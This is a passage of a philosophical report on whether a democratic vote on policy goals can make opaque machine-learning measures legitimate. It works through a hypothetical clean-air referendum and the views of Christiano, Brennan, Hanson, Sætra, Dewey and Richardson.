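# Fair procedure, good results and the legitimacy of opaque algorithmic means

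## What do legitimacy, ends, means and opacity mean?

Political legitimacy is the moral right of a decision-making body to make and enforce binding decisions. Most philosophers who write about it have states in mind, but the question of legitimacy arises for any organisation that rules people. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* also applies the standard to international agencies and local municipalities. The question has begun to arise for software too, now that governments use algorithms (step-by-step computer instructions that turn inputs into an output) to help decide on immigration, crime prevention and welfare (Chomanski 2022, *Legitimacy and Automated Decisions*).

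One way to fit such tools into a democracy is to have citizens choose the goals of government by an equal vote and leave the choice of measures to someone or something else, such as a ministry of economists or an algorithm. This report calls that arrangement democratic control of ends. If nobody can understand the algorithm, it is unclear whether a vote on the goals gives it any right to impose the measures. Philosophers disagree about what gives anybody such a right, but some of the disagreement is only about words, and this section clears up that part first.

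### Legitimacy, belief, authority and justice

The German sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when the people living under it believe in it, whether because it is old, because they have faith in the ruler or because they trust its legality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) classes this as a descriptive concept. It is useful to social scientists because Weber thought that faith in a social order makes it more stable than self-interest or habit can. A survey could establish whether a government has legitimacy in this sense, but not whether it has a moral right to rule. A dictator with effective propaganda may have wide public support and still lack that right. Similarly, nine in ten citizens might trust a machine with a good record, but their trust would not settle whether it had such a right.

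Not everyone draws a sharp line between what people believe is legitimate and what is morally justified. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which draws on both. From here on, legitimacy means the moral right.

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) distinguishes authority, the power to place others under a duty to obey, from legitimacy, which concerns what the ruler may do. He uses taxes as an example. If the state's demand for tax does nothing to make you morally required to pay, the state lacks authority in that case. The state acts illegitimately if it jails you for not paying when it is morally wrong to do so.

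The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a liberty to issue and enforce directives, a power to create duties by issuing them, and a full right to rule, which includes both and adds a claim against interference. Legitimacy in the sense above is closest to the liberty. Most theorists agree that when a command creates a duty, the duty comes from the command's source, not its content. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to that limit, just as they would have if the legislature had chosen 50.

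Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy brings authority with it. Historically, most thought it did, including Locke, and many still do. William Edmundson holds that a legitimate state may issue directives without creating even a provisional duty to obey them, unless further conditions hold. Arthur Applbaum argues that legitimate rule makes people liable to have their duties changed, which is different from already having a duty. A body could therefore have the right to enforce a measure on people who had no duty to comply with it.

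The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a doctor a theoretical authority because a diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something. A practical authority, by contrast, gives people reasons to act. A system that predicts the effects of policy better than anyone else is plausibly a theoretical authority on policy, but that doesn't settle whether it has practical authority.

Justice is also distinct from legitimacy. Estlund imagines a properly working democracy that passes a tax law after ample debate, and the law charges you somewhat more than is fair. The law is unjust, but Estlund thinks it is still legitimate. Something like this must be possible for legitimacy to be useful, because people who disagree about justice need a way to live under common laws while they disagree. John Rawls took legitimacy to be a weaker demand than justice, so that unjust institutions can be legitimate,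 but just institutions always are. Philip Pettit thinks a state can have either one without the other. For him, a state is just if the order it imposes protects everyone's freedom, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. Jean Hampton and Allen Buchanan, by contrast, hold that legitimacy itself requires a minimum of justice.

### Ends, means and side constraints

Ends are the goals a public decision serves, and means are the measures chosen to reach them. If a revenue agency wants to recover unpaid tax, that is its end, and the rule it uses to pick people to audit is a means. Whether something is an end or a means depends on the decision. Recovering tax is a means if the decision is about how to pay for hospitals.

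A side constraint is a limit on which means anyone may use, however well those means would serve the end. The legal scholar John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that if an accurate decision were all that mattered, cruel treatment of witnesses could be justified whenever it made the decision more accurate. A ban on such cruelty is a side constraint because it rules out some ways of reaching an accurate decision without adding a new goal to the trial.

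Voters can impose side constraints, such as a cap on a programme's cost, but other constraints would hold even if no voter had asked for them. Locke thought that consent could never empower a ruler "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" the people who gave it. On that view, no referendum could authorise such measures either, whatever goal they served.

### Three accounts of what makes rule legitimate

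Danaher sorts theories of legitimacy into instrumentalist, proceduralist and mixed ones. This classification works well enough as long as nobody relies too heavily on the distinction between a procedure and its outcome, which is blurry. For example, the suffering of a mistreated witness looks like a fault in the procedure, but it could equally count as a bad result.

Instrumentalists hold that a procedure's legitimacy depends only on the quality of the results it tends to produce. A procedure is a tool for achieving a goal such as cutting crime or raising well-being, and the better it does this, the more legitimate it is. It can make a bad decision and still be legitimate if its results are generally good. Danaher was not sure that anybody holds this view in its pure form, but Richard Arneson published *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* in 2003. The Stanford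 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he and Steven Wall judge institutions by how closely they approach an ideal egalitarian distribution. Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) describes a related but stricter view, which he calls a correctness theory, on which each decision is legitimate if and only if it is correct.

Pure proceduralists hold that a decision is legitimate because the procedure behind it was fair, whatever the result. They usually argue that if citizens share no standard for telling good results from bad ones, legitimacy can only come from a fair way of settling the matter. They disagree about what makes a procedure fair. Some require only a vote that gives everyone's preferences equal weight. Others also want public discussion beforehand, and in the version Danaher describes, the people a decision affects must be able to understand what is going on and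 contribute to it.

On mixed accounts, legitimacy depends on both the procedure and its results. Danaher prefers a view of this sort and accepts that it will sometimes force a trade-off between the two. Estlund's epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge) holds that a decision is legitimate because it came from a generally acceptable procedure that tends to decide better than chance. It is classed as a mixed account here because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Estlund among the alternatives to both pure views. This classification is open to dispute, since Danaher mentions Estlund in a footnote alongside writers who stress results.

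### Opacity

Danaher uses the word algocracy for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit human participation in public decisions. He means systems that already exist and can operate inside an ordinary bureaucracy, such as software that picks out likely tax evaders, rather than a machine that seizes power for its own purposes. A human official may have to ask for each list of suspects ("in the loop"), may watch the software work and be able to override it ("on the loop"), or may have no part in the process ("out of the loop"). Danaher models his worry about algocracy on an older one about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best.

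A decision process is opaque when the people subject to it cannot understand the reasons for its decisions. Opacity differs from what Danaher calls hiddenness, the covert collection and use of people's data, which is a privacy problem. A government could collect all its data with full consent and still make decisions that nobody understood, or it could spy on everyone and then apply a simple rule.

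Processes can be opaque for several reasons. Chomanski adopts the best-known classification of these, which Jenna Burrell published in 2016. The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. A company protects its algorithm as a trade secret, or a government agency hides how it selects people for audit so that they can't game the test. Disclosure removes this source of opacity, though it may be politically hard to get.

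Lack of technical skill is another source of opacity. Reading and writing code is a specialist's job, so a published algorithm may mean nothing to most of the people it affects. Training can solve this in principle, since a citizen who learned the skill could follow the process, but somebody has to pay for the training and people have to want it, which is a serious obstacle.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is a mismatch between how machines optimise and how people reason. Engineers supply a machine-learning system with a large set of examples, and an automatic procedure, rather than a person, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs fit the examples well. Because the procedure aims only at a good fit, nothing makes it select numbers that correspond to ideas a person would use. A human planner who closes a cement works can explain that it stands upwind of a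 city and gives off dangerous dust. A trained system may have reached the same decision by combining ten thousand measurements, each with a small effect that depends on all the others.

Disclosure and training do not remove this kind of opacity. Someone who has every file and can read every line still faces a mass of numbers that does not break down into reasons small enough to hold in mind. Burrell's point applies to computer scientists as much as to anyone else.

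Chomanski writes only that algorithms of this kind *may* remain inscrutable forever, and Danaher mentions researchers who were already trying to build more interpretable ones, though these apparently do worse in other respects. A different kind of system could therefore remedy the opacity. Opacity is also a matter of degree, and it depends on who is trying to understand the system. Danaher observes that engineers who call a system interpretable often mean that trained colleagues can interpret it. The definition above concerns the people who have to live with the decisions, most of whom lack that training.

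People can know what an opaque process is for. Danaher's example is Amazon's "chaotic storage" method, in which software assigns each arriving item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know the method is meant to save space and time, but they cannot find anything without the software because no human could keep track of all the bar codes and free shelves.

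### A vote on clean air

Now suppose something similar happens in an imaginary country where air pollution kills 20,000 people every year. The government holds a referendum in which every adult has one vote, and a clear majority votes to halve those deaths within ten years for no more than 40 billion dollars. Halving the deaths within ten years is the end, and the spending limit is a side constraint. The ballot included nothing about the means.

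The law that called the referendum hands that part to a machine-learning system. Other countries have used the system for thirty public-health programmes, and twenty-eight met their targets, far better than panels of human experts managed in comparable programmes. The system only has to be very good at this task. It need not be a superintelligence, which is an AI system far better than any human or group of humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including the choice of policy.

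Its binding measures take effect without the approval of any minister or parliament, and inspectors fine people who ignore them. In the first year the system closes two cement works and leaves a third, dirtier one open. It bans wood stoves in some valleys but not in neighbouring ones, and bans lorries from one motorway between four and six in the morning.

The owner of one of the closed works wants to know why the system picked hers and not the dirtier one. The government gives her the code, the training data and every number in the model, and pays a team of engineers to spend a year examining them for her. The engineers still cannot give her a reason. They can tell her that the software is working as its designers intended, and that the measures it issued in the past have usually achieved their goal.

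She had a vote in the referendum, like everybody else, and may even have voted for the goal. Is the vote on the goal enough to make the measures legitimate?

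## Why let the public choose the ends and experts choose the means?

The clean-air referendum applies an old idea, that the public can know what it wants without knowing how to get it. Reformers wanted to hand policy to civil servants and economists for this reason long before anyone thought of handing it to software. People hire plumbers for the same reason, but a householder can see whether the pipe still leaks. Much of the argument about leaving the means to experts is over whether voters can see comparable evidence that a policy has worked.

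### Three models of experts and politics

In the 1960s the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three ways experts and politicians might share the work of government. His essay appeared in English in 1970 as *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*.

The decisionist model comes from Max Weber. Politicians choose the values, and experts tell them which measures would serve those values. Weber did not think that reason could settle which ultimate values to adopt, so the politician's choice is ultimately an act of will. In the clean-air referendum, the whole electorate makes that choice instead. Weber gave the public a smaller role, and Habermas complained that it could pick leaders but that their decisions stayed outside public discussion.

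On the technocratic model, experts work out what the situation requires, and politicians decide only what science has left open. The imaginary country would hold no referendum, because the system would infer the need for cleaner air from the data. Habermas rejected this model because he thought it treated questions about how people want to live as if they were technical problems.

Habermas doubted that anyone can settle values and techniques separately, so he preferred what he called the pragmatistic model, which owes a good deal to the American philosopher John Dewey. In this model, experts and politicians keep talking to each other, and the public joins in. A new technique can change what people want, and their wants can redirect research. The referendum would then be only a first round, and voters could reconsider the target if the system's results showed that halving the deaths meant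 shutting the main employer in two towns.

Only the decisionist model sharply separates ends from means. The best-developed recent defence keeps that separation but allows much of the exchange between the two sides that Habermas wanted.

### Christiano's division of labour

That defence comes from the American philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012) starts from how little time people have. The economist Anthony Downs had argued in 1957 that voters are rationally ignorant, because one vote almost never changes a result and so a self-interested voter gains almost nothing by studying policy. Christiano thinks the problem would remain even if voters were unselfish. A citizen who cares deeply about good government still has a job, a household and a fair claim to some rest, while drafting and assessing policy is full-time work for many people.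 Talent doesn't solve the problem, since a physicist understands labour economics no better than any other non-specialist.

Citizens generally can't judge means, but Christiano argues that they are better placed to judge aims, because people learn about values and their own interests through ordinary life, without studying them. A nurse on night shifts doesn't need statistics to know that she would pay a higher bus fare for cleaner air. By "basic aims" he means everything people value for its own sake, the trade-offs between those things, and any side constraints on what the state may do. The clean-air ballot covers the target and the spending cap, which are both aims in this sense.

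Theories in social science can reflect the background of the people who hold them, but Christiano thinks that choices of aims reflect it far more. Someone excluded from voting on aims therefore has more to lose than someone excluded from a seminar on the minimum wage.

Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, adds that modern societies have no moral experts whom everyone could accept. Some people may well be wiser about values than others, but there is no public test for this wisdom. Drawing on his theory of public equality, he argues that any official ranking would look like a decision to favour some people's interests. This argument would hold even if most voters were mediocre judges of aims.

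Finally, Christiano says that citizens who set the aims are still "in the driver's seat" as long as everyone else faithfully pursues those aims. A taxi passenger is a slightly better comparison, since someone else does the steering. The passenger can't drive, but she controls the trip by naming the destination, provided the driver goes there. Christiano himself calls the condition that others faithfully pursue the citizens' aims "a very big if".

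His design is more complicated than a referendum. Parties assemble packages of aims, citizens choose among the packages by electing representatives, and the representatives bargain until they have a majority. Legislators then begin turning the aims into law, and administrators do most of the rest. The aims have to be reasonably definite ("cleaner air" is too vague), with some indication of which should give way when they conflict.

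### How citizens can keep experts faithful

Once citizens have set the aims, the people who choose the means may pursue aims of their own, or they may be loyal to the citizens' aims but know too little to achieve them. Economists call the first a principal–agent problem, which arises because whoever hands out the job cannot watch the person doing it. The second concerns knowledge, and Christiano calls a decision process "truth sensitive" if it does not disregard the best available science. Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón had argued in 2006 that democracies fail this test, since American voters support minimum wages and tariffs against what they took to be the findings of economics. Christiano replies that economists themselves disagree about both policies.

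He relies on four mechanisms to deal with disloyalty and ignorance together, and none of them requires voters to learn economics.

Solidarity is the willingness of people with a shared background or cause to advance each other's aims. Christiano's example is people with AIDS, who share both an illness and a sense of injustice. A party or campaign group can create the same bond between an economist and the members who can't follow her equations. They trust her because she shares their aims, and such solidarity is most useful when they have little chance of monitoring her.

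Overlapping understanding works like a chain of interpreters. Suppose one person knows subjects a, b and c, and another knows b, c and d. The first can explain some of a to the second in terms of b and c. The second can pass some of this on to a third person, who knows c, d and e, and so on until it reaches people who know nothing about a. In practice, an economist explains a model to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to everyone else. Each step loses something, and the detail a listener would need to choose between rival theories tends to get lost. Christiano thinks the loss is significant even for the theory of international relations and much greater for physics, with economics in between but probably closer to international relations. Interpreters can also check the experts, because each understands enough of the expert's work to notice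 some of its faults.

Competition between parties gives people a motive to look for those faults. Each party has its own experts, who are eager to show that the other side's policy rests on bad science. These experts also watch their own politicians, because they want their party's aims to succeed.

Sanctions punish whoever gets caught. Economists can shame a colleague who endorsed a foolish policy, and legislators can stop consulting her. Activists can withdraw support from a politician, ministers can remove officials who stall, and voters can vote out the government. Christiano stresses that all these penalties depend on knowledge from the other mechanisms.

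Suppose some legislators draft a bill that ignores the relevant research, and social scientists in their own party notice. The social scientists embarrass the staff working on the bill, some of whom are half-experts with reputations to protect. They also explain the likely consequences to the party's activists, who threaten to make trouble. The legislators change the bill, though most of the people who forced the change have not read the research.

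Christiano allows politicians to choose among the theories that the expert community has not ruled out, even if they can't say why their favourite is better than its rivals. He thinks such a choice can still be legitimate if the theory has substantial support among experts. So he already accepts a good deal of opacity, since neither the politicians nor the people who elected them need to understand the reasons for the theory. But he insists that expert approval is a reliable guide only where the four mechanisms are present to a significant degree.

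Citizens also influence what experts study. A patients' association may direct research to an illness nobody had thought to investigate, and people affected by a policy can report facts that don't fit the theory behind it. Christiano thinks this influence makes the science better as well as more democratic.

In *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (2015), the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija objects that Christiano asked only whether the system was in fact reliable. Citizens might not know whether it was, and would then be trusting it blindly. She wants them to have evidence about the experts' character and reputation, or about whether the four mechanisms are working, so that they have some reason to rely on the experts' reasoning even if they can't follow it.

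Christiano accepted Prijić-Samaržija's criticism and came to think his original picture was unattractive, because citizens could choose aims and never learn whether anyone pursued them. He had resisted her demand for confidence that those aims were being pursued because he feared it would require voters to know what experts know. She persuaded him that the same four mechanisms could also provide this confidence. If a party relies on science that the field now considers seriously deficient, there are warning signs that voters can recognize without understanding the science.

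### Brennan's objections

Jason Brennan, who wrote *Against Democracy*, thinks voters are so badly informed that democracies often adopt bad policies. He gives Christiano credit for admitting that voters can't judge means, but argues in the Bleeding Heart Libertarians post *Values-Only Voting?* that this admission defeats Christiano's proposal.

Christiano compares this division of labour to a yacht. The owner chooses the destination and the captain sails there, and the owner is in charge because he can fire the captain. This works because the owner can tell Bermuda from Haiti when he arrives, even if he'll never know whether a better captain would have got there sooner. Brennan thinks voters have no equivalent way to check. If they elect a Full Employment Party, whose only goal is to reduce unemployment as far as possible, and unemployment has doubled four years later, they can't tell from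 the result alone whether the party failed or did the best anyone could in terrible conditions. To find out, they would need the social science that Christiano says they lack. They could ask experts instead, but then they would have to work out which experts to believe, and voters who were good at that might not need the division of labour. Brennan also worries that people who leave means entirely to others will get even worse at judging them.

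Brennan doubts that voters are competent to choose aims either. He thinks they have the same biases and partisan loyalties about values as about facts, and just as little incentive to think carefully. Both he and Christiano have taught students who could not master the most basic issues in political philosophy, even though they had got into university and had grades at stake. Brennan also argues that nobody can sensibly rank the environment against growth without knowing how much of one must be given up for the other, which is one form of the claim that means and ends cannot be separated.

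Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, raises the problem that even voters who understand their own values perfectly may express them badly. Two descriptions of the same option can lead people to choose differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. Since pollution now kills 20,000 people a year, the clean-air ballot could describe the same target as saving 10,000 lives a year or as accepting 10,000 deaths a year, and the two wordings might not win the same majority. Whoever words the ballot therefore holds some of the power it was meant to give voters. Ivanković wants Christiano's list of experts to include people who understand such effects, which is sensible but gives voters one more group of experts to monitor.

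### What survives of the objections

Warnings from rival experts answer perhaps half of the yacht objection. Voters don't have to work out for themselves what unemployment would have been under another government. If the Full Employment Party was following a crackpot theory, rival economists have every reason to say so publicly, and voters can learn from them that the theory was bad.

Citizens can't learn much more than that. Christiano claims only that if no alarm sounds, the expert opinion behind a policy is probably not seriously deficient, and he grants that citizens can't evaluate many disputes among experts. Suppose half the country's economists blame the party for the rise in unemployment and the other half blame a world slump. A voter would have little basis for deciding which half is right.

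But Brennan's owner is not much better off. If he asked to go to Bermuda and a hurricane left him in Haiti, he would have to know a lot about sailing to decide whether the captain deserved to be fired. In both cases, results are useful evidence only to the extent that they depend on the quality of the work. Voters can learn little from one term of one government because so much else happened in those four years. They can learn more from a long run of similar jobs, since good and bad luck tend to even out. That makes the clean-air system, with twenty-eight successes in thirty programmes, easier to judge than the Full Employment Party. But experts still have to check that the thirty programmes were comparable and that nobody falsified the figures.

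In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), Christiano also answers the general charge, made by Brennan and other sceptics, that voters are incompetent. He attributes to them a crude version of Downs's theory, in which voters are mostly selfish, act only as individuals, and can act on good grounds only if they understand the reasons themselves. Surveys seem to support the theory, since between 30% and 60% of people get basic questions about politics wrong.

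Christiano replies that democracies do far better than the theory predicts. They tend to protect basic rights better than other governments and to avoid famine. People who gain the vote also begin to benefit from government. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who argues that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 greatly improved the fortunes of African Americans in the South, and of poor whites whom poll taxes and literacy tests had also burdened. Hardly anyone grasps the reasons behind a doctor's advice or a mechanic's repairs, but people who rely on them mostly get what they wanted.

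In another post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan agrees that democracy does better than the crudest model predicts, but disagrees about why. He argues that how people vote significantly affects policy and that ignorance makes government worse. Both this claim and Christiano's about the Voting Rights Act could be true.

Christiano offers decent evidence that badly informed people can use a vote to promote their interests. But the evidence doesn't test voting on values alone, because it comes from democracies in which parties offer ends and means in one platform and voters judge both as best they can.

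Brennan's students are also weak evidence, because an exam in political philosophy tests whether people can state and defend principles. Someone can fail it and still know that she would rather have clean air than cheap cement. His doubts are more convincing when applied to trade-offs, since working night shifts doesn't teach anyone why a figure should be 40 billion dollars rather than 60. But even if voters are poor at such questions, Christiano's point about moral experts still stands. It requires only that nobody can show, by a standard everyone could accept, that they would choose aims better than voters do, so Brennan would have to produce such a standard to refute it.

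### Hanson's betting markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposes that betting markets, rather than officials and committees, choose the means. Under this system, which he calls futarchy and describes in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), elected representatives would define a formula for national welfare, and statisticians would measure welfare after the fact. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise it, and a proposal would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would do so.

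For the cement works, this might be done with lives saved standing in for Hanson's much broader formula. A contract pays one dollar for every thousand lives saved in the tenth year of the programme. People trade it in two markets. Trades in one count only if the government closes the works, and trades in the other count only if the works stay open. Once the government decides, everyone in the market whose condition failed gets their money back. If the contract trades at $9.20 in the "close" market and $8.70 in the "open" market, traders expect closure to save about 500 more lives in that year, so the government closes the works.

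The gap between the two prices estimates how outcomes would differ with and without the policy, which is what the Full Employment Party's voters needed to know. Traders have a reason to get it right, because they lose money if they don't. But the estimate can mislead. If traders expect the government to close the works only after alarming news about pollution, the price in the "close" market will reflect that news as well as the effect of closing. Also, only one of the two forecasts can be checked against what happens, because the government will either close the works or keep them open.

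Futarchy keeps a kind of competition and a harsh financial sanction, but it drops solidarity and doesn't require people to understand one another. The owner of the cement works would learn only that one price, $9.20, was higher than the other, $8.70. Individual traders might have reasons they could explain to her, but she couldn't learn those reasons from the price.

### Sætra's technocracy of machines

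Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, would let AI choose the means. His first premise is that a society should judge policies by its fundamental values, and that finding those values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that a society should adopt the policies that best serve those values. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics. Sætra asks what would follow if the third premise were true, without claiming that it was in 2020.

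To set technical questions aside, Sætra imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box", which takes goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests, its policies beat those of human experts by a wide margin, without any major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it arrives at them. Sætra thinks the society should use the box. His defence is "shallow" because it considers five political objections and leaves out matters such as bias and privacy.

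The first two objections are that people need politics to flourish and that they won't regard a government as legitimate if they take no part in it. He answers that they would still help decide what a good society is, and might find that easier than joining today's policy debates. To the objection that computers should not make decisions affecting human wellbeing, he replies that this would also rule out brake assistance in cars. If nobody can follow the machine's reasoning, he says, people can judge it by its results, much as politicians already judge economists. He adds that if something goes wrong, the law can hold the makers responsible, or a human oversight council can answer for it.

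Some of these replies do not fully answer the objections. Sætra words the objection about participation in terms of what people will *deem* legitimate, which is Weber's sense of the word and not the moral right to rule. Sætra also says that AI is transparent as long as nobody hides anything, even if people struggle to understand it, but that kind of transparency would not satisfy the owner of the cement works. Danaher had already pointed out a weakness in the comparison with economists, which is that existing opacity in government does not justify adding a more serious kind.

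Sætra's conditions are more useful than his replies. He says people must keep democratic control of society's core values and direction. They must be able to step in or scale the system back, and have a fallback if it fails. He mentions the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour. People must also supervise the system for bias and side effects, because its makers may build in their own values and most of them want to make a profit. He proposes the oversight council for this, and calls both the council and a public educated enough to support it vital preconditions.

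The clean-air country has met only the condition about values. Even if it set up a council, it would still face Brennan's question. If deaths from pollution rise in the third year, did the system fail, or did it do the best anyone could in a year of forest fires?

### Which safeguards could carry over to an algorithm?

Christiano designed his mechanisms for human experts who can check one another. Solidarity is the mechanism that most obviously depends on the experts being human. A voter trusts an economist whose reasoning she can't follow because they belong to the same movement or have lived through the same thing, and she has no such tie to an algorithm. Voters also need to check whether the goal in the software matches what they meant. The argument that an algorithm is more loyal than any economist, because its designers gave it the voters' goal and no career to worry about, already assumes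 that the two match.

Overlapping understanding can't explain the system's reasons to the public, because even the engineers who spent a year on the cement case don't have an explanation that a policy analyst could simplify. They can explain only how the system learned. But overlapping understanding can still inform the public about results. Epidemiologists understand how to estimate deaths from bad air, health reporters understand the epidemiologists reasonably well, and readers understand the reporters.

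Competition among experts could partly carry over to opaque systems. The government could commission several systems from separate companies, publish their forecasts and score their accuracy, which is close to what Hanson proposes for traders. But human experts also attack each other's reasoning before a policy takes effect, which is more valuable. When two opaque systems disagree, an observer learns that at least one is wrong but may have to wait years to find out which. If they agree, it may only be because they learned from the same flawed data.

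A government can switch off or replace an algorithm, courts can fine the company that built it, and voters can remove the ministers who insist on keeping it, although nobody can shame the algorithm itself. These sanctions require no insight into the system's reasoning, but somebody has to notice that it has failed. Because the other mechanisms provide so little evidence, people will have to rely mostly on measured results. The people who count the deaths must therefore be independent of the system and its maker. Reports from the public would also help, for example if people in a valley where stoves are still legal start turning up in hospital. But both kinds of evidence arrive only after the harm has begun, whereas an economist can object to a bill while it is still a draft.

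The expert filter is the hardest safeguard to carry over to an opaque system. A panel of air-quality scientists could review each measure and veto any that no respectable theory supports. They would probably pass the early-morning lorry ban, since they can imagine a reason for it, but they might veto leaving the dirtiest cement works open. Yet if the system is better than they are at choosing measures, some of its best choices will look indefensible to them, and those choices are why the country wanted the system. The panel would have to either veto them and give up the system's advantage, or pass them because of the system's record and so stop checking them against theory.

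## Can means be chosen without also deciding ends?

The clean-air voters chose a target and a spending cap, and the worry so far has been whether the system would pursue the target faithfully and competently. But even a system that is faithful to the target can decide other things that voters care about just as much. If choosing the means also settles questions of value, voters who choose only the ends control less than they seem to.

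The value judgements made after a vote matter to every account of legitimacy. A pure proceduralist may think that an equal vote makes the goal legitimate, but nobody voted on those later judgements. An instrumentalist who takes the standard of good results from the ballot needs a ballot complete enough to rank the measures. For an epistemic proceduralist such as Estlund, the referendum can't make an answer legitimate if voters were never asked the question.

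### Two plans for clean air

In its second year, the system compares two plans that each cost 38 billion dollars, which is under the cap. Plan A saves 10,000 lives a year, but it demolishes the homes of 3,000 families in one region to make room for a freight railway. Plan B saves 9,900 lives a year and demolishes nothing. If the objective counts only lives, the system selects Plan A.

The vote to halve the 20,000 annual deaths doesn't show that voters chose A, even though A would save 10,000 people and B only 9,900. They probably didn't mean that getting from 49.5% to 50% was worth 3,000 homes, and the ballot gave them no way to say so if they did. With a lower target, such as 9,000 lives, both plans would pass and the system would need another rule to choose between them. Nobody voted on whether that rule should be "save as many people as possible", which would select A, or "disturb as few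 people as possible", which would select B.

Leaving homes out of the objective may look neutral, but it isn't. Suppose the system scores each plan like this, where w is the weight it gives to a home:

score = lives saved per year − w × homes demolished

Plan B scores 9,900 whatever w is, and plan A scores 10,000 − 3,000w, so A scores higher only if w is below 1/30. An objective that counts only lives sets w at zero, so the system would demolish every house in the region if that saved one more person.

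The case for A is stronger than it first looks. The families lose their homes once, while the railway saves an extra 100 people every year. Over twenty years that comes to 2,000 lives, or three homes lost for every two lives saved. Many people would accept this if the families got good new houses, but others would object to putting the whole burden on one region. How many years to count, and whether it matters that one region bears all the losses, are also questions of value. A may well be the right choice, but the complaint is that the system settled a conflict of values that nobody had voted on.

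With an opaque system, people may not notice the conflict. A minister who picked plan A would have to sign the demolition orders, and her officials would probably tell her about plan B. If the system's objective doesn't include homes, nothing in it would make the system report that a nearly equal plan spared them.

### Dewey on learning what an end is worth

One response is that the voters should have given fuller instructions. Christiano could agree, since he counts trade-offs and side constraints among the aims that citizens choose. But John Dewey's work suggests that voters often couldn't have given those instructions in advance.

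Dewey argues in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) that ends arise within action, as consequences people foresee while deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his view with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She could drag a log across it, but the only one long enough is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. By the time she has worked out how to reach the lake, she may no longer want to go there. Dewey thinks it would be irrational to treat the lake as a fixed goal before finding out how difficult or dangerous it would be to reach.

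Perhaps the walker applied priorities she already had, such as safety over scenery. Dewey answers with the example of a man buying a suit, who usually cares more about price and durability than style but needs this suit for job interviews. He might decide that style matters more than usual because he has to make a good impression, or that durability hardly matters because he'll wear the suit only once. Dewey thinks the man decides how much each quality matters while comparing actual suits, because his old priorities may not fit the new situation.

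Similarly, a voter may have no idea how many demolished homes she would accept to save a life, or she may abandon the figure she had in mind when she sees the map. Brennan's doubts about trade-offs, which he raised on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, were about voters who know too little. Dewey's argument applies to well-informed voters too, because nobody can study the choice between A and B until someone has drawn up the plans.

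The standard objection to Dewey is that people can't judge means without some fixed end. He conceded that all deliberation stops at something a person simply holds dear, but added that she can question it later. I think that is a reasonable answer, though it doesn't show that ends have no value apart from the means. Saving a child from asthma seems good even if the only available treatment costs too much.

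The clean-air case depends only on the more modest claim that people often change their view of an end when they learn what they must give up for it. In many cases their view stays the same. If the system bans lorries from a motorway before dawn and nobody minds, the original vote still reflects what people want. But nobody can tell from the ballot which measures will be like the lorry ban and which will be like plan A.

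### Richardson on agencies with vague orders

Governments faced this problem long before they had software. The LPE Project, a site about law and political economy, describes a common "agency instrumentalist" view in which the legislature expresses the will of the people and agencies carry it out mechanically. The site names the philosopher Henry Richardson's *Democratic Autonomy* (2003) as a notable exception.

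In *The Principle of Restraint*, Badano (2019) sets out Richardson's argument. Legislators often have to give agencies vague values to pursue, because the same value requires different things in different cases and nobody can foresee them all. They also give each agency several values that conflict. Officials therefore have to decide what the values mean in practice and which should take priority, as well as how to achieve them.

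Richardson's example is the US National Park Service, which critics attacked for spending less than other agencies on preventing deaths at the Grand Canyon. He replies that the park's main purpose is to let people enjoy wild nature. Visitors' safety matters too, but the park should pursue it in a way that fits this purpose, with discreet warning signs rather than miles of fencing. Richardson calls this reasoning specification. Officials narrow an end by adding clauses about when and how to pursue it, choosing clauses that make the agency's ends fit together. He contrasts this with weighing values by intuition, which an official can't fully explain to others. He thinks officials owe the public an explanation because they use public power.

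An official in the clean-air country might reason that the point of clean air is to let people live well where they already live, and so narrow the goal to "halve the deaths without moving whole neighbourhoods". A resident who disagreed could challenge that reasoning. When the system picks plan A, it also in effect narrows the goal, to "halve the deaths, whatever happens to the houses", but nobody can examine how it reached that choice. Richardson's argument gives the system's defenders some support, since it shows that unelected bodies routinely make value judgements and can do so acceptably. But those bodies have to be able to explain their judgements, which an opaque system can't do.

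Estlund (2005), in *What's So Rickety?*, criticises Richardson's wider theory of democracy, which relies on fair deliberation aimed at the truth but does not claim that such deliberation produces good decisions. Estlund objects that if only fairness matters, choosing policies at random would do just as well. This objection largely does not affect Richardson's account of agencies.

Badano acknowledges that specification works only when an agency's ends are fairly close together. If the Park Service had to subsidise hotels as much as protect wild nature, officials deciding whether to allow a huge hotel at the best viewpoint could only choose one end over the other. The trade-off between lives and homes looks more like the hotel case than the warning signs case, so even a conscientious human agency might have no good way to settle it alone.

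### The central-bank comparison

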